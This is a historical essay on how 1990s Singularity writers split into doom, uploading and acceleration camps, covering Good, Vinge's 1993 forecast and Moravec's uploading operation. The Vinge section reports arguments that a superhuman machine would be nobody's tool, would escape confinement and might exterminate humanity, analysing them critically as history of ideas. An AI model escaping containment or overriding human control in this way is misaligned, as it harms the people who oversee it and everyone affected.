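# Doom, uploading or acceleration: how the early Singularity writers of the 1990s divided

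## The terms and the people

In the 1990s a small group of writers, many of them subscribers to a single email list, argued about what would follow if technology produced minds more capable than human ones. They called that event the Singularity. A doomsday camp thought it would probably destroy or subjugate humanity. An uploading camp welcomed it because people could join in by moving their minds into computers. An acceleration camp wanted it as soon as possible, and from 1999 its members went by the name Singularitarians. Other writers considered the Singularity neither good nor bad in itself, either because the outcome would depend on circumstances or because nobody could predict it.

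These people used the same terms but did not always mean the same things by them, and some of their disagreements about the future were partly about definitions.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Most of them started from an idea older than the list, from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor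 Vinge reprinted the passage, including the proviso, in his own forecast, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Good's argument implies that machines would keep getting better, but not how quickly. It leaves open how much better each new machine would be and whether the next improvement would be harder to find than the last.

Good also expressed both hope and fear about the result, thirty years before camps formed around either view. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yet in 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, he had written that the explosion might lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

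### Three meanings of one word

In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (30 November 1996), Hal Finney reminded his fellow subscribers that they had been using "the Singularity" to mean different things.

Some took the word literally, to mean an infinite rate of progress. Ordinary exponential growth never produces one, because a quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. A curve such as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is a fixed date in the future, has no finite value at *T*. With time measured in years, it equals 1 a year before *T*, 10 about five weeks before, and 1,000 about nine hours before. A subscriber writing in July 2001 stated the same requirement, that the slope of progress become infinite before some fixed point in time, and thought that this might never happen.

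Others meant a horizon, a point in history beyond which people who came earlier could not comprehend events. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a partly rewritten copy of the movement's own questions and answers, noticed an odd consequence. A horizon moves with the observer, so a Singularity of this kind should recede as people approach it. (They preferred a different definition again, the moment when technological progress is at its fastest, before physical limits such as the speed of light slow it down.)

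The remaining sense of "Singularity" is runaway growth of intelligence, or Good's explosion, whether through machines or improved people. Finney thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, the list's most impatient advocate of the Singularity, used the word in this sense.

Vinge's own usage combined superhuman intelligence with the horizon. In September 1998 he reduced his claim to two points, in a message that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) posted to the list as *Singularity: Vinge responds*. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than past ones. Neither point requires anything infinite. In a second message, which Hanson passed on three days later, Vinge explained why he did not just call it a horizon. He granted that somebody who became greater than human would properly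 see a horizon. But he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and "horizon" suggested that the same person would still be there on the far side. He thought one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that the description misses most of what happened.

Finney's post shows that whether the Singularity has already arrived can depend on which of these senses is meant. He wrote that if the Singularity is a horizon, humanity is already in the middle of one, since people from a few thousand years ago would find most present-day activities incomprehensible. He was doubtful about a Singularity in the sense of runaway intelligence. Researchers had predicted breakthroughs in artificial intelligence since the 1950s but had made almost no progress, and he considered both AI and uploading very uncertain within three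 decades.

People who put a date on the Singularity tended to reason from computer hardware. Krieger and colleagues reported 2035 as the most common guess, and guesses of this kind rest on simple arithmetic. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second. A personal computer of 1998 managed about 2 × 10¹⁰. A hundred of them cost as much as hiring one engineer, so an engineer's wage bought 2 × 10¹² bits a second, or one fifty-thousandth of a brain. If performance per dollar doubled every two years, closing that gap would take sixteen doublings, or 32 years. This calculation covers only the hardware and is no evidence that anybody would know how to program it.

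### Who used the word first

List members also disagreed about where the term came from. Finney credited Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that Finney might be mistaken, because he had first met the term himself in Vinge's postscript to a short story. Hanson, introducing a 1998 debate in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, gave 1993 as the year of Vinge's first article on the subject.

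All three overlooked "First Word", a 900-word opinion piece by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry has it as the earliest citation, and quotes Vinge's recollection that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982.

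The word had appeared earlier, in a looser sense, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, which recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993, but he thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, not the creation of something smarter than human, which Vinge considered essential to the idea. The 1990s sense therefore dates from the January 1983 issue of *Omni*.

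### The technologies

Uploading means copying or transferring the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Krieger and colleagues described two methods. One is to study a person's neurons and their connections closely enough to build and run a numerical model of them. The other is to replace the neurons one at a time with tiny computers that do the same job, so that the person moves into the machine with no break in consciousness and no duplicate left behind. Some earlier writers had said "downloading", but Extropians preferred "uploading" because, on computer networks, one uploads a file to a larger machine, and they expected minds to move to larger machines too.

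Intelligence amplification, or IA, means making human minds more capable instead of building separate artificial ones. Vinge used the term in his 1993 essay for the route through networks and better interfaces between people and computers. As an everyday example, he said that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. List members used the term more loosely. Finney, for example, wrote of achieving intelligence amplification through AI or uploading, which blurs the contrast Vinge had drawn.

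Nanotechnology now covers much ordinary work on very small structures, but in the 1990s argument it had a narrower meaning, which came from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed building objects atom by atom, using molecular machines called assemblers. Living cells already make complicated things out of molecules, and he expected engineers to learn to do it by design. Since an assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, assemblers could build more assemblers. Krieger and colleagues looked forward to desktop factories that would make almost anything within hours, including copies of themselves.

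Self-copying was also the source of the danger. Some bacteria reproduce in fifteen minutes. If a machine and all its copies reproduced that quickly, there would be more than a million of them after five hours. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a later paper, quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People called this the gray goo problem. A replicator needs no intelligence to do this, so somebody could fear gray goo without believing in superhuman minds.

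Unlike others on the list, Finney did not think that assemblers were close. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because the easiest way to build an assembler is with another assembler. He expected one to contain millions of atoms, and asked how much the field had progressed in the years since researchers spelled out "IBM" with individual atoms. He put more hope in biotechnology and in molecules that assemble themselves.

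### The Extropians

The people who discussed all this most persistently called themselves Extropians. Their founder, Max More, was born Max O'Connor in Britain and went to Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there, The Observer (1995) reported, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology will revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met T. O. Morrow, whom The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* identifies as Tom Bell, a lawyer. They launched the magazine *Extropy* in August or September 1988 with a first edition of fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. The mailing list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The website absorbed the paper magazine in 1997.

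The word "extropy" was meant as a loose opposite of entropy, and More defined it as a measure of such things as intelligence, vitality, opportunity and growth. The movement's principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order was a political principle, and Extropians were mostly libertarians. Their recommended reading included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and in 1991 the magazine ran essays on privately produced law and on order without anyone directing it.

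The list was large for its time. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the sociologist James Hughes wrote that the list and its offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers in a decade, most of whom had never met another Extropian in person. That figure includes everyone who ever subscribed, and surely far fewer wrote regularly. In another copy of the essay, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes described those drawn to the list as mainly young, well-educated American men who shared its radical libertarianism. Someone replying on the list in January 2002 rejected his account of the wider movement's origins as white, male, affluent and American, and pointed to figures such as the artist Natasha Vita-More, a Green and then a Democrat, and More himself, British and "not affluent". But these are individual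 leaders and forerunners, so they don't contradict his description of the typical subscriber.

The names that come up most often in the quarrel over the Singularity are these:

- Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, from which list members took the word "Power" for a being far more intelligent than humans.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the best-known proponent of uploading.
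- Max More supplied the movement's principles, and doubted that superhuman intelligence would follow quickly from human-level machines.
- Robin Hanson organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, to which he invited 34 people, Good among them.
- Hal Finney was a programmer and a careful, sceptical regular on the list.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, seventeen years old in November 1996, became the chief advocate of acceleration.
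- Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden who tried to sort out what people meant by the Singularity.
- Damien Sullivan was another of the thirteen who sent Hanson comments on Vinge in 1998.

The camps are positions in an argument, not groups with members, and one writer could hold two. In a 1988 book, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threatened human existence and argued that civilisation had little choice but to build them. In a 1996 outline for a public letter, Yudkowsky named a "doomsday faction" and an "uploading faction". He belonged to neither, but noted beside the first that it "could be true".

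A disproportionate share of the surviving argument comes from this one list, and from only part of its life. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and publishing them now would need the consent of everyone involved. The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* put the end of the private period at 1998, but Wei Dai, who made a public mirror of the archive, found posts in it from 1996 and 1997. The timeline's compiler conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. About five years of discussion are still missing, so an argument that seems to begin in 1996 may be much older. People who thought the subject foolish also had little reason to subscribe, so the archive makes them look rarer than they were. Even material that was once public has survived partly by luck. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen lamented losing his 1996 paper on routes to the Singularity. The Australian writer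 Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it the same day (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*).

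## 1983–1993: Vinge's forecast and its dangers

Vernor Vinge came to the Singularity through a story he could not sell. His first idea was to write about a person made more intelligent by a computer, but his sister persuaded him to write about a chimpanzee instead, according to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012). The chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Vinge then tried to publish the story about a human, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a note saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Campbell meant that people cannot understand a mind much greater than their own, and so cannot portray one.

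### The *Omni* article and the novel

In *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge turned Campbell's objection into a forecast. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In the passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he added that this made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, presumably to set progress back, so that the world would remain intelligible. Vinge did not say there whether the change would be good or bad for people, only that nobody could describe it.

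He built a plot on this in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to a post-holocaust adventure called *The Peace War*. Both novels feature the "bobble", a mirrored sphere inside which time stops. Jo Walton explains in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) that in the sequel everyone on Earth disappears except the people inside bobbles at the time. Publishers Weekly's reviewer counted about 300 survivors, living fifty million years from now.

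The survivors disagree about what emptied the planet, variously blaming alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. One of them argues from trends instead, in a speech quoted in the *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 study of science fiction. The speaker says that almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, and that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, the basis of all other progress. By the middle of that century, the speaker guesses, they could achieve any goal that could be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later they would still have goals, but nobody from an earlier time would understand them. The speaker therefore thinks it absurd to call the disappearance an extinction, and calls it a Singularity. Elsewhere in the novel, a group of slightly enhanced people learns to distil antimatter from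 the sun and builds a time machine, but two years later a slightly more enhanced group finds both projects boring.

The speech is only a character's guess. The *Introduction* treats it as the one explanation left after the others have failed, but *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* points out that Vinge never confirms it, and the SF Encyclopedia describes the Singularity in the novel as implied. A massacre would also leave an empty planet. So the book already allowed two of the readings that later divided the Extropians' list: humanity had died, or it had moved on, perhaps by turning its minds into software and leaving.

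### The argument of 1993

Ten years after Vinge's *Omni* piece, NASA asked him for a talk. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for the VISION-21 Symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Unlike the *Omni* piece, the paper gave premises for his forecast and a date.

Vinge began by listing four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear. Computers might become "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman being. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably consider the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since a failure on one would leave the others open. But three of the four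 depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would hold up all three.

His date also rested mainly on hardware. Because its performance had improved steadily for decades, he concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. To keep his deadline from shifting as time passed, Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

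That range was narrower than the range of expert opinion about the brain. Vinge reported on a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines had held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If performance doubles every two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes about twenty years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about sixty-six, so the date could be 2012 or 2058, depending on how much computing a neuron does.

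Vinge thought that the larger gap might never close. In that case, he expected hardware to stop improving early in the 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. This weakens the trend as evidence, because the trend could continue only if machines took over more and more intellectual work, which is part of what he was using it to predict.

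Vinge made the same concession to the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had each argued that running a program could not by itself produce a mind. If they were right, computers might become very powerful but would never develop minds. People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge seems to have conceded less later. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick reports Vinge's answer to Penrose that if neurons exploit some unknown physics, engineers can learn to exploit it too, though the research might take extra decades. In a talk about how the Singularity might fail to happen, Vinge still considered a Singularity within a few decades the most likely outcome. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, summarised the talk in *Non-Singularity scenarios*.

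Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. The first successful machine would then have computing power to spare. This fits his guess that the event would surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting a few parameters.

Good had not said how fast an intelligence explosion would go. Vinge tried to estimate its speed by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, at shorter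 and shorter intervals. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen in the next century.

The analogy works best for problems that can be solved by thinking, and less well for research that has to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to open. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies to point to for what would happen a month or a day after the event.

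The last step in Vinge's argument is the loss of predictability. Here he distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be of human quality but run much faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind would be different in kind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought that most people who speculated about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. His claim that the future is incomprehensible depends on the strong kind, because people could presumably understand what a very fast human wanted, even if they couldn't keep up. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

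Vinge named signs to look for in the meantime. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, new ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. A levelling-off in hardware performance would count against his forecast.

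### How bad it could be

Vinge did not think that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He wrote that the world after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility. He did not estimate its probability or explain how it would happen, apart from repeating Eric Drexler's remark that governments with advanced nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

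Vinge thought some possibilities might be more frightening than extinction. Much greater minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers for equipment or as components of the larger minds. Some of these lesser minds might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so dedicated to one task that a person like that in the 1990s would be put in a mental hospital. None of them would need to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to humanity.

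Vinge doubted that people could make such minds safe by confining them or building rules into them. He believed that a captive that thought fast enough would find a way out, and that strict rules would leave a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

Despite these dangers, Vinge found hope in the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he again attributed to Good. In Vinge's paraphrase, people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it, so he used his bibliography to ask readers for help.

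A powerful mind has no obvious reason to follow the rule. Somebody who treats equals well can expect good treatment back, but a rabbit cannot return a favour or punish a wrong. Vinge admitted that the payoff was hard to express in game theory and that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. He suggested that if people managed to follow it themselves, their success might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness was in general. It would be only one example of a stronger mind being kind to a weaker one, however, and it would come from a species that evolved to live in groups. A mind with a different origin might not resemble it.

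### Whether anybody could prevent it

Vinge held that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so people who forbid it merely ensure that somebody else gets it first.

This is a good argument against a ban by one or several countries, but it does not establish his claim about a ban by all of them. If every government enforced the ban, "somebody else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group that worked in secret. Competition would give them a motive, but whether they could succeed depends on matters Vinge did not discuss, such as how large and expensive the project would be, how easily inspectors could find it, and what would happen to anybody they caught.

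The motive for racing is doubtful too. Vinge had already argued that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, so a government that believed him would gain little by building one first. Racing makes much more sense for competitors who think the danger is exaggerated, or who don't realise how close they are to it, than for the terrified governments in his example.

Vinge's own views supported a better argument. He expected the decisive step to take researchers by surprise, and he thought that ordinary improvements to networks and interfaces also led towards the Singularity, mostly without their developers noticing. A law could forbid building a superhuman machine, but it is much harder to see how one could identify the dangerous step in a long series of faster chips and more convenient programs, each of them profitable and apparently harmless. This suggests that prevention would be difficult,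 but does not show that it would be impossible. A delay of several decades would also be compatible with everything Vinge said about competition, though not with his dates.

Vinge qualified the claim. He wrote that people are the initiators, and that small things trigger even the largest avalanche. People are therefore free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile, though he added that it might not be clear what the right nudge was. His own argument limits this freedom. If bans and safety rules fail because they put people at a competitive disadvantage, any gentler route to the Singularity that is also slower will fail too, so a useful nudge would have to be towards something people already wanted to do.

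### Amplifying people instead of building machines

Intelligence amplification seemed to meet that condition, since Vinge thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on human intelligence ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then making machines that match them in full. The work had also begun without anyone planning it, because every improvement in how people find and share information adds something to their natural intelligence. Amplification would also let people take part in whatever came next.

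Most of the projects he proposed were practical ones:

- Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, to find out whether a person could use the program's strength to get something better still.
- Programs that help people make decisions could take guidance from their users as well as give it.
- Local networks could turn a working group into a "combination organism" more effective than its members.
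- The Internet could serve as a combined human and machine tool. He thought it was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and told the symposium that it might bring about the Singularity first.

Direct connections to the brain were a longer-term prospect. A link that carried only 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the brain would develop with the connection already in place.

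Vinge had hoped that his survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity, but he was disappointed. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people regard competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that grew out of a predator's. He thought that even an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* as an illustration. He was sure only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. He favoured amplification because it looked easier and included people, but he did not claim to have shown that it was safe.

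### Three ways to quote one essay

People who feared the Singularity could quote the symposium text's passage on extinction, or its opening, where Vinge wrote that the human era would end shortly after the means to create superhuman intelligence arrived. But the end of the human era does not necessarily mean the end of humans. In a 1995 interview for Wired's *Singular Visionary*, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions, Vinge was asked what he meant by a singularity. He again spoke of the end of the human era, and compared the event to the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. That rise was a disaster for many animals, but it did not exterminate most of them.

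People who wanted to upload themselves could quote Vinge's best case, in which humans become their own successors and live for as long as they can make the universe survive. But they had to overlook that uploading is not one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, and that he cited Moravec, its best-known proponent, only on computer hardware. They also had to overlook his doubt that anyone who lived that long would remain the same person. He thought a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with what it had once been.

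Neutral readers could quote his conclusion. Vinge wrote that the best case would fulfil many happy dreams but, seen another way, would be a lot like the worst. He thought the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". That frame depends on minds that are separate, do not change, and communicate slowly through speech and writing. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information much faster, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. If the people involved in an event do not remain distinct, it is hard to say who has gained or lost by it. In the Wired interview he was blunter, and called things beyond the Singularity completely unknowable.

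These passages are compatible because Vinge presented both extinction and immortality as possible and gave no probability for either. The camps disagreed largely about those probabilities, so each could accept much of his essay and still reject the others' conclusions. He answered some of his critics in 1998.

### What the two audiences read

Vinge revised his NASA symposium paper into a shorter version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), after Brand asked him for a piece for *Whole Earth Review*, which had a different readership from the symposium's audience. The summer issue (Whole Earth Review, 1993), which Brand guest-edited, offered "access to tools & ideas" and featured the musician Brian Eno, the cartoonist R. Crumb and the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, among others. In his introduction to Vinge's article, Brand wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned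 in Realtime*. He thought that accelerating technology was already distorting human institutions, whether or not a horizon lay ahead.

Both audiences read that extinction was possible, that competition would defeat any attempt at prevention, and that amplified people might become a sinister elite. Both texts also include the dates and the closing passage about good and evil. But the magazine text lacks the symposium paper's subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and its abstract, so it does not open with the announcement that the human era would soon end.

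They also missed most of what Vinge had told the symposium about friendly superhuman minds. The magazine omits both mentions of the Meta-Golden Rule and a passage, inspired by Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which Vinge imagined a universe of benevolent gods and a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. The magazine version starts less alarmingly but offers less reason to hope that greater minds would be kind.

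Some of the smaller changes made Vinge sound more certain. At the symposium he had written that he would argue that a change comparable to the rise of human life was near, but in the magazine he stated it as fact. He had attributed the warning about a sinister elite to a reviewer, and now gave it as his own. He also no longer described the waking Internet as a possible nightmare. Most of these changes look like ordinary trimming for length, but one cut seems to suit the new audience. Vinge had assured the symposium that he was not proposing that AI research "be ignored or less funded", and in the magazine he dropped only the part about funding.

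## 1988–1995: The case for uploading

Uploading gave people a personal reason to welcome the Singularity. Hans Moravec argued for uploading in *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988. He described an operation that would move a patient's mind into a computer while the patient was awake, and argued that the patient would still be the same person afterwards.

### Why leave the brain

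Moravec expected machines to overtake people within a lifetime. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) based his dates on an estimate of the retina's computing power. The retina, the network of neurons at the back of the eye, sends the brain about a million results ten times a second, each reporting a feature such as a spot, a line or a movement in one patch of the view. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to calculate one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second, about the power of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

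The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 times the volume. Moravec compromised on a ratio of 10,000, and so estimated that the brain was equivalent to a computer running 10 trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to match it in forty. Using 1,000 or 100,000 instead would have moved these dates by only about seven years. His assumption that the rest of the brain computes in much the same way as the retina was riskier than his choice of ratio.

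Moravec found the prospect of being overtaken by machines disappointing. People who hoped to live for eons and explore the universe might spend the time listening to their machines explain spectacular discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering would not help much, because improved humans would still be made of protein and think with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He called such a superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". It would also be somebody else, and he wanted a way for people already alive to take part. Surgeons might transplant a living brain into a robot body, but the brain's intelligence would stay fixed, so he concluded that the mind had to be moved out of the brain.

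### The operation

The patient in Moravec's operation is fully conscious, with only the skull anaesthetised. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the surface of the brain. The hand is covered in microscopic instruments, and a cable connects it to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind but not yet programmed.

The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue, mapping its chemistry and recording the pulses that pass among its neurons. Using these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains work, the surgeon writes a program that models that layer. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

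The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the tissue's signals to the rest of the brain with the simulation's output. The patient presses and releases the button a few times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the redundant cells and sucks them out.

The hand sinks deeper and the process repeats. Eventually the skull is empty, though the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient's eyes open in a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

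Moravec's operation became the standard picture of uploading. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, one of the retellings, the surgeon has a manipulator that branches repeatedly into billions of tiny fingers. But a reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted a description of the operation at length and found the vision horrific.

Moravec thought the advantages would appear as soon as the patient turned up the computer's speed control. A mind running a thousand times faster could weigh whether to catch a dropped object while it fell. A month would feel like most of a century, so the mind would need to make itself less prone to boredom and then enlarge its memory. It could travel between planets as a message on a laser beam. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, so if an accident destroyed one machine, somebody could load the latest copy into another.

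### A person as a pattern

The argument for the operation is that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, not the material that supports it. On this view, a sufficiently accurate simulation has the same pattern, so the person survives when the operation transfers that pattern to a computer.

The button is a weak test of whether the simulation is accurate enough. The surgeon has already tuned the program to send the same signals as the tissue, so the rest of the brain receives the same input either way. The patient would report no difference even if the replaced layer had stopped contributing to conscious experience, and by the end of the operation the simulation is producing the reports. Moravec's defenders could reply that experience would then have to fade while the patient, thinking normally, noticed nothing, and that this is hard to believe. That is a fair point,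 but it doesn't depend on the button.

A few presses also cannot reveal faults that take days to appear. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected most early, imperfect brain models to go mad or attempt suicide because they got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. More careful testing might overcome this practical difficulty, but no amount of testing would remove one objection to the claim that a person is a pattern.

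Some people accept that the operation would work exactly as described but still say that it would produce somebody else. Moravec stated their objection fairly in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. They hold that the copy may sincerely believe it is the patient but is an impostor, and that a process that destroys the original kills the patient. To them, somebody with the patient's name and skills having a great time exploring the universe is no comfort to the dead patient. Moravec called this view "Body Identity" and his own "Pattern Identity".

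Moravec used a thought experiment about a matter transmitter to compare the body and pattern views of personal identity. The machine scans a traveller, knocks out the atoms one at a time, and sends a description to a receiver, which assembles a duplicate from local atoms. If nobody has switched the receiver on, the traveller is dead. If two receivers pick up the signal, two people step out with equal claims to be the traveller. On the body view, the transmitter is simply a means of execution. On the pattern view, which Moravec held, the traveller is a pattern carried by the signal, and both people who step out are the traveller.

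Moravec supported this by comparing a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" may appear in thousands of copies of a book, but it is still one message, and it is lost only when the last copy has gone and everyone has forgotten it. People are more complicated because they change, so two running copies of a person have different experiences and become two people. He thought that nobody is lost if somebody kills one copy at the instant of copying, that killing one after a year of separate lives is the murder of a unique human being, and that between those points the loss is a matter of degree.

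The analogy with a letter fails on the most important point, which is that people have experiences and letters don't. Burning one of two identical letters harms nobody, but if somebody tortures one of two identical people, only that one is in pain. Someone about to be copied could reasonably ask which of the two they will be. Moravec answers that they will be both, but neither of the two will ever experience being both.

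Moravec could reply that the question only seems to make sense because every person so far has had exactly one body. He similarly called the fear of dying when one has a recent backup an "evolutionary hangover", no more rational than fear of flying. But people can check the fear of flying against accident rates, whereas they have no such check on whether a person survives copying, because a perfect copy would report having survived whether or not the original had.

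### Gradual and sudden transfer

The layer-by-layer operation feels safer than an instant copy because there are never two complete people in the room. *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes even smaller steps, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, using relays to switch each clump out and its simulation in. Moravec did not think survival depended on going slowly. For squeamish patients, he described a single scan without surgery and a new body made "While-U-Wait", with a request to dispose of the old one properly.

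If the body view is right, replacing the brain gradually does not solve the problem. If the surgeon kept each piece of tissue alive and later reassembled the pieces, the original brain would wake up beside the computer, and there would be two claimants to the patient's identity. Moravec's version has one claimant only because the surgeon discards the tissue.

An intermediate position between Moravec's two is that a person survives as long as the process of thinking continues without a break, whatever material it runs on. Anyone who holds this view can accept the gradual operation and refuse the instant one, but must give up much of what made uploading attractive. Uploading could still give the patient a faster and more durable mind. Surviving a fatal accident through a backup, or travelling at the speed of light by laser, would require Moravec's full theory because both involve sudden copies.

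Even if Moravec was right that a person is a pattern, uploading might not preserve that person for long. He expected uploaded people to exchange memories and skills, because better ones than their own would always be available. Eventually they would remember mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of a separate self would grow fuzzy. Under his theory, changing the pattern that much replaces the person. Moravec more or less accepted this. He wrote that an immortal can hope to maintain only "a limited continuity over the short run", and that all development can be interpreted as gradual death and new birth.

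### If the machines replace everyone

Moravec also made a claim that does not depend on uploading. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he wrote that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on humanity's heritage alone or together with uploaded people. He expected competition to keep changing both until they became the same, so the two outcomes would be indistinguishable, assuming intelligent life survived in either case.

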